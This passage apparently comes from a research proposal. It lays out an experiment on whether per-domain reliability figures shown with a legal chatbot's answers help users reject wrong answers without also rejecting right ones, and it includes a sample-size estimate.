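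A direct test could use two chatbots with the same name and appearance, because presentation may affect reliance, as Dreyfuss and Raux's "black box" suggested. One would be right 95 percent of the time on legal terms and 60 percent of the time on filing deadlines, and the other would be the reverse. Every participant would answer the same questions, so researchers could separate the effect of the accuracy figures from the effect of the subject without lying to anyone.

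The experiment would randomly assign each participant to see no statement, a general disclaimer, one average reliability figure for the chatbot overall, or a reliability figure for the relevant domain beside each answer. Participants would answer each question, see the chatbot's answer, and then decide whether to change their own. They could also spend time checking an official page. Paying participants for correct answers would give them a reason to check only when it was worth the time.

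The main result would be how often people adopted right and wrong answers in each domain. If the domain figures work, people should adopt fewer wrong answers where the chatbot is weak without rejecting more right answers where it is strong. If people reject more answers in every domain, the figures are acting as a general warning. If people adopt 70 percent of the wrong answers without a statement and 60 percent with the figures, a study that shows each person one wrong answer would need about 350 people in each group for an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference.

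The experiment should end with a settlement question. Participants who see the domain figures should see this question marked "not measurable". If they follow the chatbot's advice on it more often than people who saw no statement, the good scores in other domains have made them trust a judgment that nobody has scored. Repeating the test after a month of ordinary use would show whether they still read the figures.
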